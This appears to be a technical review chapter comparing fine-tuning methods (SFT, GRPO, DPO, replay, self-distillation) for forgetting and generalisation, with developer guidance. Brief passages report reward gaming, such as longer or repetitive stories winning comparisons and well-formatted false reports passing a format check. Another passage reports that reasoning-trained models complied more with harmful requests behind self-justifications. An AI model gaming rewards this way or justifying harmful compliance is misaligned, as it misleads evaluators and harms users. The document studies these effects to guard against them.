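A small divergence doesn't guarantee that a model keeps an old skill. On "Give one odd digit", where the base model also scored 80%, the two models would score 45% and 53%. Learning to avoid 3 and 7 on another prompt lowers the score on this one, whichever even digits replace them.

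### The trade-off on four tasks

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For a fourth task, they trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA-7B, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

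Comparing a single run of each method would reveal little, because a higher learning rate often makes a model both learn more and forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods' best old-task performance at each level of new-task performance. The settings they list for the language tasks allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't come from a wider search.

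Old-task scores hardly changed as reinforcement learning raised new-task accuracy. SFT on mathematics lowered them steeply, even when it brought only small gains. The losses in chemistry and tool use were milder at first but grew quickly as the models approached their highest new-task accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off.

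### Distance from the base model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete training runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used the small digit network from the first section, which only has to give a label of the right parity (odd or even). The network first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. It then trained only on the digits, and they measured how well it still recognised clothing.

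Shenfeld and colleagues tried two arbitrary sets of correct labels for SFT. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. The two sets gave different trade-offs between the old and new tasks. But when they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, all the SFT and reinforcement learning runs followed one curve.

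A quadratic fit to that curve had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the digit experiment:

| Change from the base model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
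| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

The KL measure is convenient because it requires no data from old tasks. But a correlation between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't show that the first causes the second, since a high learning rate could increase both.

Shenfeld and colleagues got better evidence by changing the SFT targets. For each image, they calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the base model's prediction, then used SFT on labels sampled from it. Rejection sampling draws from this same distribution. The resulting models forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Training with the SFT loss can therefore preserve old skills if the targets are close enough to what the model already does. This run used only the digit network, where the closest distribution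 is easy to calculate.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on new-task prompts damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Fresh samples or negative signals?

To separate the effect of fresh samples from that of a negative signal, Shenfeld and colleagues ran one method from each cell of the first section's grid on the chemistry task:

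| | No negative signal | Negative signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed outputs from other models** | SFT | SimPO |
| **Fresh outputs from the model in training** | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

1–0 REINFORCE trains only on the model's correct samples. For SimPO, Shenfeld and colleagues used the SFT demonstrations as preferred responses and took incorrect responses from an external model.

1–0 REINFORCE caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. At the same new-task accuracy, the two methods that used fresh samples also kept the model much closer to the base model. So in this experiment, sampling from the current model reduced forgetting, with or without a negative signal.

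The test covers one task and one 3-billion-parameter model. It also doesn't rule out that negative signals help new-task accuracy or variety, as training on failures did in experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why fresh samples keep the model close to its starting point. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $\Pi$ the set of models that training can reach, and $P^*$ the set of distributions that are always correct. Under the theorem's assumptions, policy gradient training converges to

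$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

the always-correct model closest to the base model. The proof treats training as repeated rounds of filtering the model's outputs and fitting a new model to the correct ones.

The number of possible outputs must be finite, and each reward must be 0 or 1. The models in $\Pi$ must form an exponential family (the geometric property that neural networks generally lack), and each must give every output some probability. At least one of them must always be correct. Each fit must be exact, or the errors over all rounds must have a finite sum.

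Two of these assumptions conflict if taken literally, because a model that gives every output some probability can't always be correct if any output is wrong. So the theorem can only describe a limit that the models approach without reaching.

Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't fit each batch fully. In the toy example, the model that 1–0 REINFORCE trained to 99% accuracy came to favour 2. Its KL divergence from the base model, with the fine-tuned model as the first argument as in the theorem, is about 0.3 nats. The minimum at this accuracy is 0.18 nats, and the SFT model at 98% accuracy is at 2.06. Training on fresh samples kept the REINFORCE model fairly close to its starting point but didn't lead it to the closest solution.

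### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. With SFT, accuracy on the first task, ScienceQA, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. On MMMU, a general benchmark outside the sequence, the model scored 52.1% before training, 40.1% after SFT and 54.2% after reinforcement learning.

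Shenfeld and colleagues say this work attributes the advantage to negative examples, and they argue that their four-way test contradicts that explanation. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to reinforcement learning concentrating its updates on problems the model can already partly solve, and they say problems beyond its ability contribute little harmful change.

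The four-way test is consistent with this version. 1–0 REINFORCE gets no update from a problem when every sample fails, so it is just as selective as GRPO. SFT and SimPO train on every problem, however hard. In both experiments, the methods that select problems by difficulty are also the ones that sample from the current model, so a fair test would give SFT only the problems that the model sometimes solves.

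The set-ups also differ. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time, used no KL penalty and compared many learning rates. Lai and colleagues' main experiments used a small KL penalty and one learning rate per method, $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. They conclude from further experiments that the penalty wasn't the main reason for the better retention, but the choice of learning rates could account for some of the difference.

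### Correct outputs from the starting model

If staying close to the base model prevents forgetting, SFT on the base model's own correct outputs should work well. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing* with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured forgetting on those tasks that a model hadn't trained on, and on mathematics and two safety tests.

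SFT on the model's own outputs still caused much more forgetting than GRPO for similar gains on the new task. SFT on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes taught instruction following better than GRPO, but it caused even more forgetting. Generating new responses at the start of every epoch substantially reduced forgetting, even though those responses became slightly outdated during the epoch.

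This seems to contradict the digit experiment, where SFT on samples from the closest correct distribution caused the least forgetting. One possible reason is that a language model is trained on only a few responses to each prompt and can fit their exact wording, which moves it away from the distribution that produced them. Measuring the KL divergence of these models would show whether this happened.

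Chen, Razin and colleagues give an explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, which SFT minimises, is usually better at keeping probability on everything the target covers. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, forward KL did preserve slightly more of the old task. When the model had learned 90% of the new task, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

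When the model was a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the order reversed. Forward KL lowered the overlap with the old task by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. A language model probably resembles the mixture more closely. However, the forward-KL data came only from the new task, so training on it did not reward keeping the old curve.

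### How much of the gap does tuning close?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of SFT's reported forgetting comes from poor settings. They reran four of the Llama comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, using the learning rates in the released training script and a batch size of 128. Then they lowered the learning rate and batch size for SFT. Each cell in the table shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on five old tasks, in percentage points.

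| New task and model | SFT, script's learning rate | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 8 billion parameters | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| IFEval, 8 billion | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| MMLU, 1 billion | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| IFEval, 1 billion | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Retuning SFT removed most of its forgetting in all four cases. SFT then matched GRPO on MMLU with the larger model. GRPO still forgot less with the smaller model, and on IFEval with the larger model it learned more while forgetting about as much. Joshi and colleagues used only one GRPO configuration per case, so tuning GRPO as well might widen the remaining gap.

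Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate too. It reduced forgetting, but at that rate SFT on the model's own outputs did not reach the same new-task score even after ten epochs. The smaller batch may explain part of the difference, because using 16 examples per batch instead of 128 gives the model eight times as many updates per epoch. The two experiments also trained on different responses.

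Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that is given the demonstration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use and bar exam questions, and chose the settings with the highest sum of new-task gain and old-task change. In chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old tasks, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Choosing the SFT settings by chemistry accuracy alone increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1.

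Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own outputs, remained clearly better than SFT on the bar exam questions. When scores on old tasks were allowed to fall by at most 3 points, it gained 18.5 points and SFT gained only 7.3. SFT could learn two of the three tasks with little forgetting, but self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates on all three.

#### Does this overturn RL's Razor?

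The criticism applies more directly to *Retaining by Doing* than to *RL's Razor*, because *RL's Razor* had already compared the best runs from a sweep. Its SFT sweep included learning rates as low as $10^{-5}$ and batches as small as 16. The settings that Joshi and colleagues selected for chemistry, a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, are within that sweep.

The chemistry results are therefore hard to reconcile. Both teams fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from the same collection. Shenfeld and colleagues report that high accuracy required a substantial loss on old tasks, but Joshi and colleagues reached 68.6% with a loss of 1.4 points. Differences in the demonstrations or the evaluation could explain this. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the original self-distillation paper, and they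 don't know why. They didn't repeat the GRPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model from *RL's Razor*.

Their results are compatible with the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, since a lower learning rate may leave the model closer to where it started. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the size of the weight changes or the training loss could signal forgetting, but neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. They don't report the KL divergence on new-task prompts, which was the best predictor in *RL's Razor*. If their retuned models have a small divergence, both papers can be right about what limits forgetting, and training on fresh samples is one of several ways to keep the divergence small.

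### Replaying old prompts

Another way to limit forgetting is to mix old prompts into the new training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs those prompts with the model's own answers. After each task, the model answers prompts from earlier tasks, a program scores the answers, and the best ones are added to the data for the next round of SFT.

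The test used TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classification, summarising meetings and completing code. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column compares each task's final score with its score just after the model had learned it, averaged over all tasks but the last.

| Training | Final accuracy | Change since learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | 55.0% | −13.9 |
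| Self-distillation | 61.2% | −1.0 |
| Replay of original answers, 1% | 62.6% | −4.3 |
| Replay of the model's best answers, 1% | 65.5% | −2.3 |
| Replay of original answers, 10% | 66.1% | −1.4 |
| Replay of the model's best answers, 10% | 65.9% | −0.7 |
| Replay of the model's worst answers, 10% | 65.0% | −3.5 |

The percentages give the amount of replay data relative to the new task's data. Even at 1%, replaying original answers removed most of the forgetting, and replaying the model's best answers removed more. At 10%, however, original answers gave slightly higher final accuracy.

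Replaying the model's worst answers caused more forgetting than replaying the original ones, so the model's own answers don't help unless they are good enough. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to the model's own distribution in their abstract but call the score filter decisive in their discussion. The comparison between the worst and original answers supports the filter, and the comparison between the original and best answers supports a smaller additional benefit from the model's own text.

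Forgetting has to be read together with learning, because a model can't lose a skill it never acquired. Self-distillation forgot less than replay at 1%, but it scored only 27.8% on summarising meetings, compared with about 60% for the other methods. All methods used the same learning rate, so some of the differences might shrink with tuning.

### Correct answers in another style

SFT can cause forgetting even if every demonstration is correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* for a simple classifier whose output tokens fall into two classes. Tokens in the same class mean the same thing in different styles, such as "4" and "four". The teacher always picks the right class but favours certain styles.

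Suppose the right answer to a question is no, and the model gives "No" and "Nope" a probability of 0.275 each, and "Yes" and "Yeah" 0.225 each. The most likely token is then a correct one. The model is next fine-tuned on a new task whose teacher always writes "Yes" when the answer is yes, but uses "No" and "Nope" equally often when it is no. If this preference carries over to the old question, "Yes" may rise to 0.45 while "Yeah" falls to zero. The total probability of a "no" answer is still 0.55, but the most likely token is now "Yes", so always picking the most likely token gives the wrong answer.

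In the model that Liang and colleagues analyse, SFT and reinforcement learning change the probability of the right class in the same direction, but only SFT learns the teacher's style. When training starts from a classifier that is perfect on the old task and has no style preference, SFT introduces errors on that task, while reinforcement learning with exact gradients does not. The proof also requires the new task's average prompt to be nonzero and the teacher's preference to be stronger in one class than in the other.

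With a small enough step size, the SFT errors eventually disappear if training continues, so the proof applies only to a limited period of training. In simulations of eight tasks with sampled prompts, reinforcement learning also made errors, though fewer than SFT at every learning rate. But the two methods may not learn equal amounts at the same learning rate, because the reinforcement learning update on the right class is the SFT update multiplied by that class's current probability. The analysis plausibly explains how harmless preferences can damage old skills, but it covers only single-token answers and a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a full language model.

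### A protocol for comparing methods

**The old tasks should be chosen before training.** They should cover skills that the product needs, with the same prompts and grading for every run. They have to include free-response tests. In Joshi and colleagues' runs at the highest learning rate, scores on free-response tests fell by 20 to 49 points, while multiple-choice scores fell by only 3 to 8. Reading some of the failures also helps, because a model that has changed its answer format may fail a test without having lost the skill.

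Each method needs its own learning-rate sweep, over a range wide enough that the best setting isn't at either end. Batch size and number of epochs matter too, and each method should get a similar number of trials. Joshi and colleagues describe a search for SFT that needs fewer runs. It starts with the smallest batch and a learning rate in the middle of the range, then moves to lower rates if old-task scores have dropped by more than 2 points and to higher rates otherwise. This search took four runs per task, compared with 21 for the full sweep, and found equally good settings on two of their three tasks. They could choose the same settings with only three old-task tests (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) as with all nine.

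To compare how much two methods forget, the developer picks several new-task scores that both methods reach and finds each method's best old-task average at each score. A method that reaches a higher new-task score should get credit for it separately. The developer should choose settings on validation data, report results on test data and repeat the chosen runs with different random seeds.

**Measure the KL divergence on new-task prompts.** The base model writes responses $y$ to a fixed set of held-out prompts, and the developer saves its next-token probabilities at every position. For each fine-tuned model $\pi$, the estimate is the average over these responses of

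$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The same responses can be reused for every fine-tuned model, so each measurement takes only a scoring pass. The sum grows with response length, so it is unsuitable for comparing models that started from different base models.

If two methods have the same new-task score and the same divergence from the base model but forget different amounts, divergence can't explain the difference, and changes in style or format are worth checking. If the method that forgets more has also moved further from the base model, the next run should test whether a lower learning rate or better targets would keep it closer. A run on the model's own correct outputs, with fresh samples after every update, separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of a negative signal.

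## Choosing a training signal for a task

In the four-way test by Shenfeld and colleagues, fresh samples reduced forgetting with or without a negative signal. Fresh samples and a negative signal can both help the model learn the new task, but how much they help depends on how likely the starting model already is to produce good outputs.

### How far away are the good outputs?

Tajwar and colleagues ran the main early comparison, using response length as the reward in three artificial tasks so they could control which outputs were good. In the first, shorter responses were always better, so the best outputs were unlikely under the starting model. In the second, the best length was the dataset's average, which the model already produced often. The third again rewarded short responses, but the researchers drastically shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, so the data no longer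 resembled the model's own text.

| Best response | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples | DPO compared with SFT on preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Like the model's text | Faster learning, better result | Much better |
| Average length | Like the model's text | Little difference | About equal |
| Shortest | Mostly far shorter | Faster learning, better result | Much better |

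The experiment varied the freshness of the training responses by changing how many the model generated before training on them. PPO always updated on 64 responses at a time, so with a batch of 256, the last update used responses the model had generated three updates earlier.

DPO differs from SFT in its negative signal, but also in having a reference model and a weight that shrinks as training succeeds, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the negative signal. Tajwar and colleagues ran a cleaner test with ten-token responses and a known reward. Adding a penalty on rejected responses to ordinary SFT brought it close to IPO, a contrastive method similar to DPO.

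Sampling and contrastive training also worked well together. DPO on freshly sampled pairs, ranked by a reward model, did best in both short-response tasks. With real preference data, DPO improved Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B more than SFT on the preferred responses did.

Tajwar and colleagues recommend training on fresh samples when the starting model is unlikely to produce good outputs, and adding negative examples when the preference data differ greatly from what that model writes. Their results support using negative examples more broadly, since DPO also clearly beat SFT in the first task, where the data resembled the model's own text.

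However, lowering the probability of responses that the model rarely writes also causes the squeezing effect. The length tasks couldn't reveal that damage because gibberish scores the same as fluent text of equal length, and an empty response earns the highest reward when shorter is better.

Later work more consistently supports using fresh samples than using negatives. In the NFT experiments, correct samples alone produced most of the gain, but Zhu and colleagues nearly matched GRPO with wrong samples alone. Both teams used fresh samples and a verifier, so neither result shows how useful a fixed set of old negatives would be.

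### Why a reward model can help without new judgements

The advantage of fresh samples is puzzling in preference training, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the same comparisons that DPO could use directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first makes no difference.

Both routes usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

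$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Online training, which scores the model's own samples, first fits the reward $r$ to the comparisons. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus the reverse KL from the reference model. If the penalty has a weight of 1, that policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Offline DPO replaces $r$ in the first formula with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and fits the policy directly. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, DPO and training through a reward model fit the same preferences equally well and end at the same policy. The proof assumes exact optimisation and a policy network that can represent the best solution, but it doesn't require the comparisons to cover every response.

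Suppose people prefer an even digit to an odd one 90% of the time and have no preference within each group. A fitted reward model then scores even digits $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, higher than odd ones. The best policy therefore multiplies the base model's probabilities for even digits by 9 and rescales, which gives probabilities of 0.486 for 2, 0.365 for 4, 0.122 for 8, 0.020 for 3 and 0.007 for 7. DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives the same probabilities, because its margin between an even and an odd digit must also be $\ln 9$.

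Online training nevertheless outperformed offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both versions, with the same settings, starting model and number of updates. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used fewer human comparisons.

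The model wrote all the samples in one batch before training, so they were fresh only at the start. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from new pairs written by the starting model, not from continuous sampling.

#### Five explanations that fall short

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are more informative in themselves | They add no human judgements to those the reward model learned from |
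| Online training stays closer to the reference model | The gap appeared even though both versions used the same penalty |
| More samples make the optimisation easier | Adding prompts until the training set had nearly tripled barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
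| Reward models judge unfamiliar outputs better | They also judged familiar outputs better, which leaves the cause unexplained |

The first row gives an argument about information, which is weaker evidence than the tests in the other rows. A fixed amount of training may not extract all the information in the comparisons, and well-chosen samples could still help extract it. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't conclusively ruled this out.

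The most useful hint is in the last row. An ordinary reward model gives the whole response one score, whereas DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens. When both kinds were trained from the same starting network on the same data, the ordinary reward model was better at predicting held-out preferences and at choosing the best of many sampled summaries.

#### Checking can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that a good checker is simpler to learn than a good writer. For the prompt "Write eight digits that add up to 40", a checker only has to add the digits, while a writer has to consider at every step which totals are still reachable. If the first seven digits add up to 28, no last digit can bring the total to 40, so the writer has to avoid that prefix.

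A DPO model has to learn to generate good responses directly, because its logits determine each next token. Online training first fits a simpler reward model that checks responses, and then only has to find a policy that scores highly under it. On this account, the two methods can have the same best solution in theory but need different amounts of data to get near it.

In support, a reward model much smaller than the summariser chose among sampled summaries almost as well as one of the same size. Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the gap in two ways:

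- They asked for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by only about 1 point.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a particular reference summary appear in the same order. A checker for this score needs to know the reference text, and anyone who knows that text can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement. Another epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model hadn't reached a ceiling.

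These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Both tests applied online training to a model that had already been through DPO, whereas the gap of 10 to 12 points is for online training from the SFT model. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any two methods to differ. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to score summaries without seeing the reference, so inaccurate scores could explain the missing gain.

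The finding suggests a test that developers can run with little compute before any online training. If a separate reward model predicts held-out preferences no better than the DPO model's implied reward does, online training with that reward model is less likely to help.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu and colleagues made an influential claim in 2025 that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, note that this claim was based on synthetic tasks and training without long written reasoning. They found that whether SFT on mathematics solutions improves other skills depends on training length, data and model strength.

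One study trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and a program checked the answers. After one epoch, mathematics had improved, but instruction following had worsened and gains elsewhere were small, similar to the earlier finding. When training continued for eight epochs, several scores outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and passed the base model's.

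Response length rose sharply while performance was weak and fell as performance recovered. Repeating examples also helped. With batch size fixed and 640 updates in each run, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when Ren and colleagues combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 epochs.

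The content of the demonstrations mattered at least as much as the schedule. These are the scores for the same base model after eight epochs on different data:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Verified solutions, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
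| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The mixed-quality solutions come from NuminaMath, and Wu and colleagues compared DFT with SFT using a related collection. Part of DFT's advantage may therefore come from giving less weight to poor demonstrations.

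In the arithmetic game, the model combines given numbers to reach a target number. Training on it improved science and programming scores, although the data contain no knowledge of either subject. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general procedures such as checking and backtracking. The base model must already have had the necessary knowledge, so SFT seems to have taught it to use that knowledge better.

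The results for weaker models also fit this. On the same data, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models improved less than the 14-billion-parameter model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse. This smallest model kept writing long responses, as if it had learned what reasoning looks like but not how to use it to solve problems.

Training on long reasoning also made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning caused a much smaller increase. After training with reasoning, 67.3% of responses to these requests contained a self-justification such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% for the base model.

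SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both were trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, though results on general abilities were mixed. SFT had a larger model's solutions to learn from, and the two methods used different amounts of compute, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT is the better signal. It does contradict the general claim that SFT can't generalise.

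A developer who trains a model on long reasoning should run the pilot long enough to see whether scores on unrelated tasks recover after an initial fall. If responses are still long and those scores are still low after several epochs, better data or a stronger base model is more likely to help than further training.

### Reference answers without a verifier

Many datasets contain a good reference answer to each question but no reliable way to judge a different answer. A developer can still reward the model for reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards.

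The model reads the question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The program then computes the probability of the reference answer $a^*$ after that reasoning. With the log-probability as the reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

The first term applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning. The second applies SFT to the reference answer, which is placed after the model's own reasoning. The model doesn't have to sample an answer, which saves some computation.

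Using the probability itself as the reward is the same, on average, as sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match. That works for short answers but not for long ones. Suppose each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5 after one piece of reasoning and 0.6 after a better one. The whole answer then has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ in the first case and $10^{-22}$ in the second, so both rewards are practically zero. The log-probabilities differ by about 18, which is a clear signal.

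Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH problems with these results:

| Training signal | Correct, most likely answer | Correct, sampled answer | Perplexity of reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| SFT on answers, without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

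When the model always picked the most likely token, the three rewards worked about equally well. When tokens were sampled at temperature 1, the log-probability reward did much worse. This reward heavily penalises a model that gives the reference answer almost no probability, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer. Sampling then sometimes picks a wrong one.

The long-answer experiments used mathematical proofs and general instructions. As expected, the model learned little or nothing from the probability reward. The log-probability reward matched SFT by nearly eliminating the model's reasoning, which shrank from 226 tokens to 5 on the proofs, including formatting tokens. At first, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference answer more likely, so training shortened the reasoning. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made the results worse.

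Even the match with SFT on long answers has limited meaning, because it was measured only by the likelihood of the reference text. A different but equally good proof would score badly. Likelihood rewards therefore share SFT's main weakness on questions with many right answers. They make the most sense when the reference answer is short and responses are hard to check automatically. For long answers, ordinary SFT is simpler and, on this evidence, just as good.

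### Five questions before choosing

A developer can narrow down the choice by answering these questions in order.

1. **Can the model ever succeed?** To find out, the developer can sample 64 responses to each of a few hundred typical prompts and grade them. If nearly all prompts have no success, the first stage needs demonstrations or a stronger teacher, because filtering and outcome rewards have almost nothing to reinforce. A single prompt with no success is weaker evidence.

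2. **Is there a reliable verifier?** The answer depends on the model as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time, about 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 85% are wrong. The developer should therefore inspect a sample of *accepted* outputs instead of relying on the verifier's overall accuracy.

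3. **Are there many right answers?** If there are and variety matters, a single demonstration per prompt is a poor final signal. Several different demonstrations or a range of correct samples are better.

4. **Are the negatives fresh?** If the current model has just written them, they can carry a strong signal. If they are old or come from another source, the developer should give them less weight or use only the good responses.

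5. **What does sampling cost?** The average number of generated tokens per correct response is the response length divided by the success rate. For responses of 2,000 tokens, that is 4,000 tokens at a success rate of 50% and 200,000 at 1%. At the lower rate, buying a demonstration may well be cheaper. Grading adds to the cost, especially if people do it.

Reusing samples can reduce the compute needed for training. In one of the short-response tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, PPO learned about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Repeated SFT on the best samples benefited from two updates but did worse with too many, because it has no mechanism like PPO's for ignoring outdated samples.

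SFT usually comes before preference training or reinforcement learning because demonstrations make good outputs likely enough to sample. Comparisons or scores then separate those outputs from bad ones. A model that already succeeds fairly often may not need SFT first.

### Three tasks, three choices

#### A new output format

Suppose a company wants reports in a data format it invented. The model almost never produces the format unprompted, so reinforcement learning alone would be slow. Before writing demonstrations, the developer should describe the format in the prompt and sample again.

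If the model can follow a description of the task, it can write its own training data. The developer keeps the outputs that pass checks and trains the model to produce them without the description. This resembles self-distillation and keeps the wording of the training data close to the model's own, which should limit forgetting.

If the description isn't enough, the better start is ordinary SFT (not DFT) on a varied set of demonstrations.

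A parser can check a report's format easily and reliably, but it would also accept a correctly formatted report with false contents. Any later stage of reinforcement learning should therefore score the contents too. If it scores only the format, the developer should stop training once the model reliably produces that format.

#### Mathematics with checkable answers

Here, the model's success rate should determine the first stage of training. If the model solves many of the problems at least occasionally, rejection sampling is a simple baseline, and GRPO or a similar method can also use the failed attempts. Either way, the training set should consist mainly of problems the model solves only some of the time.

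When a model can't solve a problem, training on verified solutions from a stronger model can teach it methods it would hardly ever find itself. The results of Ren and colleagues favour training for several epochs on clean solutions with long reasoning, provided the base model is strong enough. GRPO can then start from the fine-tuned model. A very small model may do better with shorter solutions and easier problems, though this is a guess based on its failure with long solutions.

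When to stop training should depend on how the model will be used. If the product gives one answer per question, pass@1 matters most. If it draws many samples and checks them, a falling pass@k is a reason to stop even while pass@1 improves. After training on long reasoning, the developer should also repeat the safety tests, because math scores don't show whether the model has become more likely to help with harmful requests.

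#### Open-ended writing judged by preference

A short story prompt has many good responses and no correct answer to check them against. If the only data available is example stories, SFT is the natural choice, preferably with several responses to the same or similar prompts. If people can compare two stories more easily than they can write one, collecting their preferences is probably a better use of their time.

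A sensible first step is to collect those preferences on the current model's own stories and try offline DPO, which needs no further sampling. The developer can then train a separate reward model. If it predicts held-out preferences better than DPO's implied reward does, the developer can use it to rank newly sampled stories and train the current model on the resulting pairs.

People then need to judge the trained model's stories again. The reward model was trained on earlier text, so its scores may become less accurate as the stories change. Length needs a separate check, because preference labels often favour longer responses and the model can score higher by writing longer stories that are no better. The judges should also see several stories for the same prompt, since a model can win every comparison by writing essentially the same story each time.
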